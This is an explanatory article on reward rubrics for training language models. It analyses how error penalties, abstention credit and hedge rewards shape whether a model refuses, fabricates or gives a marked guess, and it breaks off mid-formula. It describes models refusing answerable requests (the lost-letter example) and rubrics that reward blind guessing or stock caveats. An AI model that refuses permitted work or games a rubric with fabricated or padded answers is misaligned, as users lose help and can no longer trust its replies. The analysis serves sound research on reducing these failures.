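# Reward rubrics that penalize both refusal and unmarked fabrication in language model training

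## Background: refusing, fabricating, and giving a marked approximation

A reward rubric is a written rule for scoring a language model's replies during training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more common. The choice of rubric matters a lot when a user asks for something the model can only partly supply. The model may abstain, giving no answer because it is unsure. It may fabricate, filling the gap with invented content presented as known. It may also give a marked approximation, which is its best attempt with the guesses identified. Researchers have proposed several rubrics intended to make marked approximations score higher than fabrications without making abstaining the safest choice.

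### A lost letter

Suppose a woman has lost a 400-word letter from her aunt but still has the notes she took when she read it: "Thanks for boots. Roof leaking, Alf mending it. Don't sell the boat. Come at Easter." She gives a model the notes and asks for the full text of the letter.

The model could refuse on the ground that it has never seen the letter and that writing one out would be dishonest. The first point is true, but the refusal is unwarranted because the model could have met at least part of the request by drafting something useful from the notes.

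The model could also write 400 fluent words about boots, chapel and a wet spring and present them as the letter, which would be unmarked fabrication. Or it could write the same 400 words and add a note at the end saying that the text is a reconstruction and may contain inaccuracies. The note is accurate, but it applies equally to every sentence.

The remaining option is to mark the basis for each sentence: "Thank you for the boots [notes]. They arrived safely [inferred]. I wore them to chapel on Sunday and Alf laughed at me [invented]." If a cousin later disputes that the aunt wanted the boat kept, the woman can see from the marks that the line about the boat rests on her own notes. The blanket disclaimer would make that line look as doubtful as the one about chapel.

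Invention is sometimes acceptable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article. OpenAI counts a reply that supplies them as compliant, because it isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Similarly, if a user wanted a letter in her aunt's style for a novel, the model wouldn't need to mark an invented detail, such as a chapel. A grader therefore has to determine what the user expected before penalizing anything as fabrication.

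### Two things a mark can convey

A mark can show how likely a claim is to be true, or whether its content was known, inferred or invented. People often use one phrase for both ("I think she mentioned chapel"), but the source of a line doesn't determine how likely it is to be accurate. In the reconstruction, "I hope this finds you well" would be invented, though the aunt quite probably wrote something like it. "Don't sell the boat" comes from the woman's notes, but she may have written it down wrongly.

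Most of OpenAI's example hedges, such as "I think", "I believe" and "It might be", express how likely a claim is to be true. One, "If my sources are correct", refers to the claim's source. By default, OpenAI wants the model to express uncertainty in conversational language like this and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer requests them.

To check a statement of likelihood, a grader needs to know what is true, and nobody can look up the text of a lost letter. The tag "[notes]" is easier to check because the grader needs only the notes in the prompt. Origin marks are harder to check when the content comes from the model's training, since no list exists of what a model has retained.

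Stated confidence may also track something other than the chance of being right. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. The trained confidence followed true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains it followed output consistency, the degree to which a model's answers concentrate on one option. A model that always gives the same wrong answer would then report high confidence in it. Long replies may differ from multiple-choice answers, but the finding is a reason not to take a trained "I'm fairly sure" at face value outside the subjects of the training.

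### How a score teaches refusal or guessing

Some fabrication begins before any reward is applied. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to reproduce the statistical distribution of a large body of text. Facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, give the model nothing to generalize from. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always outputs "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fail to reproduce the distribution of the text.

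Reinforcement learning comes later and can push in either direction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for it, samples a group of replies to each prompt, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average score. Replies above the average become more likely and replies below it become less likely. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction.) A reply that scores zero therefore becomes more likely if the group's average is below zero.

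In this example, a hard question gets a group of eight replies, of which two are correct, one is an abstention and five are wrong. The table gives each reply's score minus the group average under three reward schemes.

| Reward for correct / abstaining / wrong | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / −1 (punishes errors only) | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 (pays for correct answers only) | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
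| 1 / 0 / −1 (ternary reward) | +1.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |

If the reward only punishes errors, with −1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, abstaining scores as well as answering correctly. When the model's best answer has probability q of being correct, answering earns −(1 − q) on average, which is below zero unless q = 1. Training on this reward therefore favours refusal, even on questions the model would usually get right.

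Rewarding only correct answers creates the opposite problem. An abstention then scores as far below average as a fabrication, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues make the same point about tests with 0–1 grading, where a model that always guesses when unsure outscores a similar model that signals uncertainty accurately and never fabricates.

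The ternary reward assigns separate values to correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Whether an abstention scores above or below the group average depends on the question. On the earlier hard question, it scores above the average. On an easy question with six correct replies, one abstention and one error, the group average is +0.625 and the abstention scores 0.625 below it. The size of the penalty for errors sets the confidence threshold above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

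The choice of scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, but if each error subtracts a point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

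GRPO compares replies within a sampled group, so it can only reinforce replies that appear in that group. If the model never abstains or marks a guess, rewarding those behaviors has no effect.

### Schulman's two-stage proposal

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the lead developer of ChatGPT, presented an approach that deals with this problem in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023. The lecture became the Berkeley News podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

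According to the AI news site The Decoder, Schulman described a model in the lecture as holding a graph of facts from its training data. Fine-tuning on example answers, which he called behavior cloning, then teaches the model how to turn that graph into replies. If the examples ask for the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains the answer, the model learns to output what it knows. If they ask for the title of the film about Han Solo and the graph lacks it, the model learns to answer without knowing, even though the example answer was correct. Training on incorrect answers can also teach the model to withhold what it does know. The people who write the examples cannot see the graph, so they cannot tell which of these behaviors they are teaching.

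His remedy was to first fine-tune the model on example answers that express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error. Reinforcement learning would then teach it when to do these things, which examples alone can't teach. He thought this was feasible for short questions because models seemed able to estimate whether they knew a simple answer.

The Decoder's account describes the scheme without giving reward values, but it reports why Schulman thought the right values were hard to obtain. OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers a person would prefer. It did not effectively signal how much better the preferred answer was, which a model needs to learn the fine boundary between answering and hedging. Human graders also approved of what sounded right and sometimes lacked the information to check it. Long replies added to the problem because they usually mix true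 and false statements; in the extreme case, a hundred lines of code contain a single error. Schulman suggested using other AI models to help with training, an idea that has since grown into rubrics applied by a language model as judge.

### Five outcomes and their ranking

For a short question, combining the correctness of an answer with the presence or absence of a mark, and adding abstention, gives five outcomes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The possible outcomes were:

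- correct unmarked: the right date, stated flatly;
- correct marked: the right date, with "I think";
- abstention: "I don't know";
- wrong marked: a wrong date, with "I think";
- wrong unmarked: a wrong date, stated flatly, which is what the model produced each time.

The list ignores how specific an answer is. "Sometime in autumn" would have been correct and unmarked, and less use than a date.

In the *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025, OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore lowers the rank of a right answer and raises that of a wrong one. OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, it wants models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and to take more care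 as the doubt or the stakes rise.

The document's worked examples make fewer distinctions than its ranking. For a hard mathematics problem, OpenAI shows one reply that admits failure and another that gives a flawed solution but flags a doubtful assumption. It labels both "minor issues", although the ranking places giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one.

The lost letter fits the ranking badly. Almost every filled-in sentence is wrong as a claim about the aunt's exact words, so a strict reading would place the refusal above the marked reconstruction. Yet elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI says that the assistant should typically "take a stab" at a request and tell the user what further information would help. The conflict eases if the grader treats marks of origin separately from expressions of doubt. A sentence tagged "[invented]" can't be a wrong claim about what the aunt wrote,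 because it makes no claim about that. A grader that recognizes only hedges like "I think" can't give credit for such a tag.

In its September 2025 essay, OpenAI sorted replies into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, and called errors worse than abstentions. This simpler order agrees with the ranking of five, but it has no category for marked approximations, so a trainer cannot use it to decide whether one should score higher than an abstention.

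OpenAI has revised its *Model Spec* three times since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* describe the December 2025 revision as new principles for teenage users plus minor edits. The August 2026 revision clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

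OpenAI's note on the October revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions adjusted behavioural defaults and the retirement of most detailed style guidance. It does not mention the ranking, so the five-place order is best cited as the October 2025 text. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to its predecessor. The document remains a statement of aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect it.

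A ranking also leaves open the problem that Schulman raised in 2023, because it orders the outcomes but doesn't set the size of the gaps between their rewards. For example, the five outcomes, in the order listed, could have rewards of 1, 0.9, 0, −0.1 and −0.5, or of 1, 0.5, 0, −1 and −3. Both sets follow OpenAI's ranking. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct, a marked attempt earns 0.2 on average under the first set, an abstention earns 0 and an unmarked attempt earns −0.05, so the marked attempt is the best reply. Under the second set, a marked attempt earns −0.55 on average and an unmarked one −1.8, while an abstention still earns 0, so the model does best to say "I don't know".

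## Theory: how a penalty for wrong answers sets a confidence threshold

An unmarked reply can be a right answer, an abstention or a wrong answer. The rewards a trainer assigns to these three outcomes determine the confidence threshold at which a model should start answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) set out the algebra for this threshold in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a Nature paper that revises their 2025 preprint. They describe OpenAI's published ranking of outcomes as vague and warn that badly chosen numbers would let an overconfident or underconfident model outscore one that expresses uncertainty appropriately.

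### Why right-or-wrong grading never favours abstaining

Most tests of language models give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for "I don't know". They observe (Observation 1) that under 1-or-0 scoring, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer.

The proof assumes a finite list of possible replies, some of which are abstentions. The grader scores every abstention 0 and every other reply 0 or 1, with at least one reply scoring 1. The model is given all this information except which replies score 1.

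1. An abstention always scores 0, so its expected score is 0.
2. At least one reply scores 1. It can't be an abstention, so it must be an answer.
3. For each answer, take the probability, according to the model's beliefs, that this answer scores 1. Since some answer is certain to score 1, these probabilities add up to at least 1.
4. A finite list of numbers that adds up to at least 1 must contain a number above 0. The answer with that probability has a positive expected score, which beats the abstention.

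A birthday has 365 possible dates, leaving aside leap years, so the best guess has an expected score of at least 1/365. That gain is tiny, but the score includes no penalty to offset it. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change the result because, as Kalai and colleagues pointed out in the preprint, the grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

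The proof assumes that a correct answer exists. If a question has none, guessing and abstaining both score 0, so neither is better. The result also does not describe how models actually behave. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, even though abstaining cannot raise accuracy.

### Deriving the threshold

Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points, while a correct answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. If the model's best answer has probability q of being correct, the expected score for answering is

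q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−L) = q − L(1 − q).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging q − L(1 − q) > 0 gives q(1 + L) > L, and therefore

q > L/(1 + L) = t.

When q = t, the two replies have the same expected score. The penalty that produces a threshold of t is L = t/(1 − t), which is the odds corresponding to t. With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if the odds of being right are better than three to one.

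The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of q. Abstaining scores 0 throughout.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer when an error costs 3 points and abstain when it costs 9. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold. By its own formula the penalty should be 3, and a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two-thirds.)

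The same reasoning works for any three rewards, as long as a correct answer earns more than a wrong one. If a correct answer earns c, an abstention a and a wrong answer w, the threshold is (a − w)/(c − w). The threshold is therefore 1 for the reward that only penalizes errors and 0 for the one that only rewards correct answers. It is always below 1 when the penalty is finite and a correct answer earns more than an abstention.

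The right penalty depends on how much an error would harm the user. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up elevator capacity limit, which could do far more harm. The simplest choice is L = 1. Anthropic used it for the "net score" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It also fits the index in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues), where a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0. Kalai and colleagues consider the resulting 50% threshold arguably better than a threshold of zero, but not appropriate everywhere.

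### Credit for abstaining

A trainer who wants to avoid negative scores can give partial credit for abstaining instead. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. If the model's answer has probability q of being correct, answering has an expected score of q, so the model should answer when q > t.

This is the error penalty on a different scale. With t = 0.75, the rewards are 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each gives 0.25, 0 and −0.75, and multiplying by 4 gives 1, 0 and −3. In general, subtracting t and dividing by 1 − t turns the credit into the penalty L = t/(1 − t). Neither step changes which reply has the highest expected score, because the first subtracts the same constant from every reply's score and the second multiplies every score by the same positive number.

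The two versions give different totals but rank the models the same way. On the SimpleQA results given earlier, with 0.75 credit for abstaining, o4-mini scores 24.75 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 61. With a penalty of 3, they score −201 and −56. A model that abstains every time would beat both, with 75 points on the first scale and 0 on the second. The negative totals make it easier to see that both models do worse than always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues still use the credit version because they find its incentive easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

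The choice matters even less when training with GRPO. The standard algorithm subtracts the group's average score, which removes the constant, and divides by the spread of the scores, which removes the multiplier, so it makes the same adjustments under either version. In a variant that skips the division, adjustments are 1 + L times as large under the penalty version, so questions with high penalties would dominate training unless the trainer compensated.

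### Why some questions have to stay open

A threshold only matters if the model is asked questions on which q is low. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining always leaves some such questions, even if the training text contains no errors.

The earlier rule of thumb, that the share of birthdays seen once sets a floor on the error rate, is a simplified form of their result. The full version assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list. A question is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability, a model trained on these data satisfies

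error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration: how far the model departs from the training distribution in the share of its output to which it gives high probability. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million training examples, the second and third terms add up to about 0.02, so if the singleton rate is 20%, the error rate must be at least about 18% minus δ. With 10,000 examples and the same singleton rate, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the bound is negative and doesn't rule out an error rate of zero. The bound also gives no useful minimum for country capitals, which appear so often in the training text that their singleton rate is close to zero.

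The formula counts facts seen once, but the errors it guarantees are on facts the model never saw. An estimate due to Alan Turing connects the two. If you draw repeatedly from a large collection, the share of your draws that turned up exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be new. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the text occur once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the text never gave. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* then relies on the fact that a model's output can't depend on an answer it has never seen, so the model would do no better or worse if the correct date were drawn after training.

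On such a question, q is 1/365, so a guess has an expected score of about −0.99 under a penalty of 1. No reward scheme can raise q, because the information isn't in the model, but a scheme can make the model abstain.

The theorem doesn't rule that out, since a model that always abstains satisfies the bound because its δ is large. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The bound shows why a pretrained model needs to learn to abstain, and it doesn't imply that the model can't.

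### Reading characters and sitting exams

The threshold long predates language models. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters from documents such as cheques, looked for the recognition system with the lowest expected loss, given a weight for the consequences of each decision. He also considered minimizing errors at a fixed rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives an optimum rule for rejecting a pattern and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. *kNN Confidence and Rejection* (Dalitz) describes the rule as a threshold on the probability of the class, below which the machine rejects the pattern.

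The algebra is the same as before, with losses in place of rewards. Suppose a misread character incurs a loss of 1, a rejected character a loss of d, and a correct reading no loss. If the likeliest reading has probability p, accepting it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the machine should accept when p > 1 − d. A rejection loss of 0.25 sets the same threshold as an error penalty of 3. Allowing rejections makes sense when someone can easily deal with the rejected case, and *Learning with Rejection* gives the example of a spoken-dialogue system that routes a caller to a customer representative.

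In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues list exams that penalize wrong answers or give equivalent credit for blanks, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the American Mathematics Competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. They stress that the instructions state the grading rule, and that candidates often know how confident they must be for a guess to be worthwhile.

A much milder penalty than those in the table can still remove the reward for blind guessing. On a question with five options, a blind guess is right one time in five. A penalty of a quarter of a point gives t = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. A candidate who can rule out one option has q = 0.25 and should guess, since the expected gain is 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.06 points. With a penalty of 3, candidates should answer only when they are fairly sure.

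An old worry about such penalties is that scores reflect willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. Suppose two students face ten questions with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and each student has a 60% chance of getting any question right. The first answers all ten and can expect 2 points. The second leaves them all blank and gets 0, despite knowing just as much. The second student's choice may be reasonable, because if the questions are independent, answering all ten carries a 17% chance of a negative total, which some students might badly need to avoid. The threshold formula assumes a test-taker who cares only about the average score. The example shows that temperament could affect exam results, but how much it does is an empirical question.

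A model's low score under a single penalty could mean that it can answer few of the questions correctly, or that it can answer a fair number but abstains at the wrong level of confidence. Repeating the questions under several penalties helps to distinguish these explanations, provided the model is told which penalty applies.

### Stating the penalty in the question

That condition is the basis of the open rubric, which Kalai and colleagues define as a question that makes clear to the test-taker how errors and abstentions will be scored. Traditionally, the model has not seen error penalties, because graders apply them only after it has replied. In an open rubric, the prompt might state that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the prompt would instruct the model to make its best guess.

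An example shows why stating the penalty helps. Suppose a model has a 60%, an 80% and a 95% chance of being right on three questions. A bold version of the model answers all three, and a cautious version answers only the last. From the table, under a penalty of 1, the bold version's expected total is 1.7 points and the cautious version's is 0.9. Under a penalty of 9, the totals are −3.5 and 0.5. Neither policy is best in both cases, so if the penalty is hidden, a developer has to choose one without knowing which will score better. A model that is told the penalty can match the better expected total in both cases by answering all three questions in the first and only the last question in the second.

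In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues also argue that stating the penalty in the question makes grading objective, even if the number is arbitrary or random. They say the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of an error, but that harm varies with the problem, the application and the users, so developers would struggle to agree on a hidden value. They want mainstream benchmarks to state the penalty, because a separate hallucination test would leave the incentive to guess in place on all the other benchmarks.

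The proposal concerns evaluation, but a trainer could also use it by varying the stated penalty from prompt to prompt and rewarding the model accordingly. The aim would be what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, in which the model answers or abstains as the stated threshold requires, without reporting a probability. An auditor checks this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates across thresholds. Existing models show some sign of being able to respond to such instructions, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one.

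They acknowledge the serious problem that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test with a hidden rubric is closer to ordinary use. If its scores suited the context, such a test could also check whether a model can judge how bad an error would be. The woman who wants her aunt's letter back won't specify a 3-point penalty for errors. A model could follow every stated threshold and still have a poor default for her request. The algebra doesn't supply a default, so somebody has to choose one or train the model to infer it from the situation.

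### When the model misjudges its chances

Everything so far depends on the model being able to estimate q. Chow likewise assumed, as Dalitz notes, that all the classes and probabilities were known beforehand. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of data and tested this on remote-sensing images.

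The loss from a bad estimate can be large. Suppose a model acts as if it were 80% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time. Under a penalty of 3, it will answer because its estimate implies an average gain of 0.2 points per question, but it will lose an average of 0.6. A higher penalty will prevent some of these answers, but also some in subjects where the model's estimates are accurate.

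On the questions included in training, reinforcement learning can work from results alone, without an explicit confidence estimate, because GRPO already favours abstaining on those the model mostly gets wrong. On a new question, though, the model has to detect from something in the question or in its own processing that it should abstain. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence followed accuracy only close to the training data, which is a reason to doubt that one threshold will work equally well in every subject. Setting a threshold for each subject would be the obvious analogue of the remedy for images, but someone would first have to measure where the model's estimates go wrong.

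### Replies that are neither right nor wrong

The derivation also assumes that every answer is either correct or incorrect, which fits questions about birthdays better than it fits most requests. The penalty L is the same for a date that is off by one day as for one that is off by six months. Some questions are also ambiguous. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a reply about mobile phones. No grader could detect this error from the question and reply alone.

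The assumption fits long replies least well. The preprint counts a biography as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Under a penalty of 1, the model should therefore refuse to write it, although on average 19 of the 20 claims would have been correct. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it would be natural to count degrees of error here. Scoring each claim separately would avoid the refusal, but a grader would need to split the text into claims and check every one.

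The scheme has no separate score for marked approximations. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple, and say it would be desirable to adapt evaluations to replies such as "I would guess...". Until then, a grader has to put "I'd guess 14 March, but I'm not sure" into one of the existing categories. If it counts as an answer, it earns 1 or loses L just as the bare date would, so the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. If it counts as an abstention, it earns 0 even when the date is right, so the model would score the same if it left the date out.

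## Theory: how to pay for a marked answer

The natural fix is to give marked approximations their own two rewards, one if the answer is right and one if it is wrong. The five-outcome version below extends the algebra of Kalai and colleagues, but they did not publish it.

### Five rewards and two cut-offs

| Outcome | Reward | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct unmarked | 1 | 1 |
| Correct marked | a | 0.7 |
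| Abstention | −r | 0 |
| Wrong marked | −m | −0.2 |
| Wrong unmarked | −L | −2 |

Assume a is between 0 and 1 and m is smaller than L, so a mark reduces both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. The penalty for abstaining, r, is zero for now.

If the model's best answer has probability q of being correct, the expected rewards are

- q − L(1 − q) for giving it without a mark;
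- aq − m(1 − q) for giving it with a mark;
- −r for abstaining.

A marked answer beats abstaining when aq − m(1 − q) > −r, which rearranges to

q > (m − r)/(a + m).

Dropping the mark gains a further 1 − a if the answer is right and loses a further L − m if it is wrong. It is therefore worthwhile when (1 − a)q > (L − m)(1 − q), or

q > (L − m)/((L − m) + (1 − a)).

In the worked example the lower cut-off is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and the upper one is 1.8/2.1, or about 0.86. The model should abstain below 0.22, mark its answer between 0.22 and 0.86, and state it plainly above that.

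| q | Unmarked | Marked | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.7 | −0.11 | **0** |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | **+0.25** | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.4 | **+0.52** | 0 |
| 0.95 | **+0.85** | +0.66 | 0 |

With the same penalty of 2 and no option to mark, the model would abstain up to q = 0.67 and answer flatly above it. When marking is allowed, marked answers replace some of those abstentions and some of those flat answers. At q = 0.5 the model gives a labelled guess instead of saying "I don't know", and at q = 0.8 it hedges instead of answering flatly.

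### When marking is never the best reply

Badly chosen rewards can leave no room between the two cut-offs. To see when this happens, keep r at 0 and take a question with q exactly at the old threshold, L/(1 + L). Abstaining and answering flatly both earn 0 there. A marked answer earns (aL − m)/(1 + L), which is above 0 only if

m < aL.

If the marked answer doesn't score highest at that point, it doesn't score highest at any value of q. At lower values it scores even less, while abstaining still scores 0. At higher values the flat answer's lead over it grows, or at least doesn't shrink.

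The two sets of rewards used earlier to illustrate OpenAI's ranking both pass. The first (1, 0.9, 0, −0.1, −0.5) makes marking best between q = 0.1 and q = 0.8. The second (1, 0.5, 0, −1, −3) makes it best only between 0.67 and 0.8, so the model in that example did better by abstaining at q = 0.3.

The rewards 1, 0.5, 0, −2 and −4 also follow OpenAI's ranking, but marking is never strictly the best reply under them because m equals aL. A mark halves both the gain and the loss, so a marked answer has half the expected reward of a flat one. If that expected reward is positive, the model should drop the mark, and if it is negative, the model should abstain. The same is true of any scheme that shrinks the gain and the loss by the same factor. For marking to be the best reply in some cases, a mark has to reduce the loss by a larger proportion than it reduces the gain.

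The Decoder's account of Schulman's lecture gives no values to check against this condition. The condition does support his complaint about ranking-based reward models, because a trainer could rank all five outcomes correctly and still give the model no incentive to hedge.

A trainer can choose the rewards and penalties more easily by treating the scheme as two bets on the same answer. The first bet wins a if the answer is right and loses m if it is wrong, and the second wins 1 − a or loses L − m. A model that abstains takes neither bet, one that gives a marked answer takes only the first, and one that gives a flat answer takes both. Suppose the trainer wants cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.9, or odds of 1/3 and 9. If a = 0.7, the loss should be 0.7 × 1/3, or about 0.23, on the first bet and 0.3 × 9, or 2.7, on the second. So m is about 0.23 and L is about 2.93. The trainer could pick a different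 a and get the same cut-offs with different penalties.

### A flat penalty for refusing

A trainer worried about unwarranted refusals might subtract a penalty, r, for every abstention. In the worked example, setting r to 0.1 halves the lower cut-off from 0.22 to 0.11. Setting r to 0.2 lowers it to zero, so abstaining never scores higher than answering.

When r = 0.2 and the model is asked for a birthday it has never seen (q = 1/365), a marked guess earns about −0.1975 on average, while "I don't know" earns −0.2. The model should therefore invent a date and put "I think" in front of it. If r is larger than m, even a date that is certain to be wrong scores higher than an honest abstention.

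The refusal penalty r does surprisingly little to prevent the refusals it was meant to stop. Since r doesn't appear in the upper cut-off, it changes the best reply only on questions where q is below 0.22, and the model would get most of those wrong. Even without the penalty, a marked answer at q = 0.5 earns 0.25 points more than a refusal. The penalty might speed up training by widening that gap.

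Penalizing only unwarranted refusals would be safer, but the grader would then have to identify which questions the model could have answered. One rough guide is how many of the other replies in the same GRPO group were correct.

### A free mark goes on everything

At the other extreme, setting a = 1 gives a hedged right answer the same score as a flat one. The upper cut-off then rises to 1. A model that is 99% sure of an answer should still add "I think", because hedging doesn't lower its score if the answer is right and saves 1.8 points if it is wrong. Every answer is then hedged, as with the blanket disclaimer at the foot of the aunt's letter, and the user can infer from the mark only that q is above the lower cut-off, which is now 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17.

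If a checklist rubric awards a separate point for acknowledging uncertainty, a marked answer scores higher than an unmarked one even at q = 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general problem with rubrics that add up points for separate criteria. In its medical example, a correct triage decision and a reminder to stay hydrated earn the same number of points, although the reminder takes hardly any skill. A stock caveat is at least as easy to produce. To test the incentive to add such easy items without any training, the researchers altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the score considerably, while a paraphrase with the same meaning changed it by about one point.

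*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, allows one to three hedges in a caption of 150 to 300 words, then multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks exponentially with each extra hedge. This should discourage blanket hedging, but the penalty depends on the number of hedges, not on which claims were doubtful. A caption of a blurred photograph may need six justified hedges, and it would still be penalized. Reducing the reward by 1 − a is better targeted because it applies only to hedged claims that turn out to be right. The multiplier also works only when the reward is positive, since shrinking a negative reward would encourage extra hedges.

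### From a mark to a stated probability

In the worked example, "I think" covers every probability from 0.22 to 0.86, which isn't much help to someone deciding whether to rely on the answer. The model could instead state a probability c that its answer is right. The trainer then needs a reward formula that makes reporting c = q the model's best choice.

Some reasonable-looking formulas reward exaggerated confidence. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose the trainer penalizes the absolute difference between the reported confidence c and y. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − c) + (1 − q)c. A model that is 60% sure has an expected penalty of 0.48 if it honestly reports 0.6 but only 0.4 if it reports 1, so it does better by exaggerating.

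Squaring the distance removes the problem. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking forecasts, is (c − y)², with lower scores being better. Its expected value is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is smallest when c = q, and the second doesn't depend on the number the model reports. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

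Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built a training reward on this rule. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The model writes an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reward is correctness minus the squared confidence error:

R = y − (c − y)².

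A right answer therefore earns 2c − c² and a wrong one earns −c².

| Stated confidence c | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +0.51 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | +0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 |

Each row is a pair of rewards like a and −m, so the model can choose from a range of marks. An answer given with zero confidence earns nothing whether it is right or wrong, like an abstention under the ternary reward. If the model could report only 0, 0.5 or 1, the cut-offs from the earlier formulas would be 0.25 and 0.75, so the model should round q to the nearest available value.

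The expected reward is

q(2c − c²) − (1 − q)c² = 2qc − c² = q² − (c − q)².

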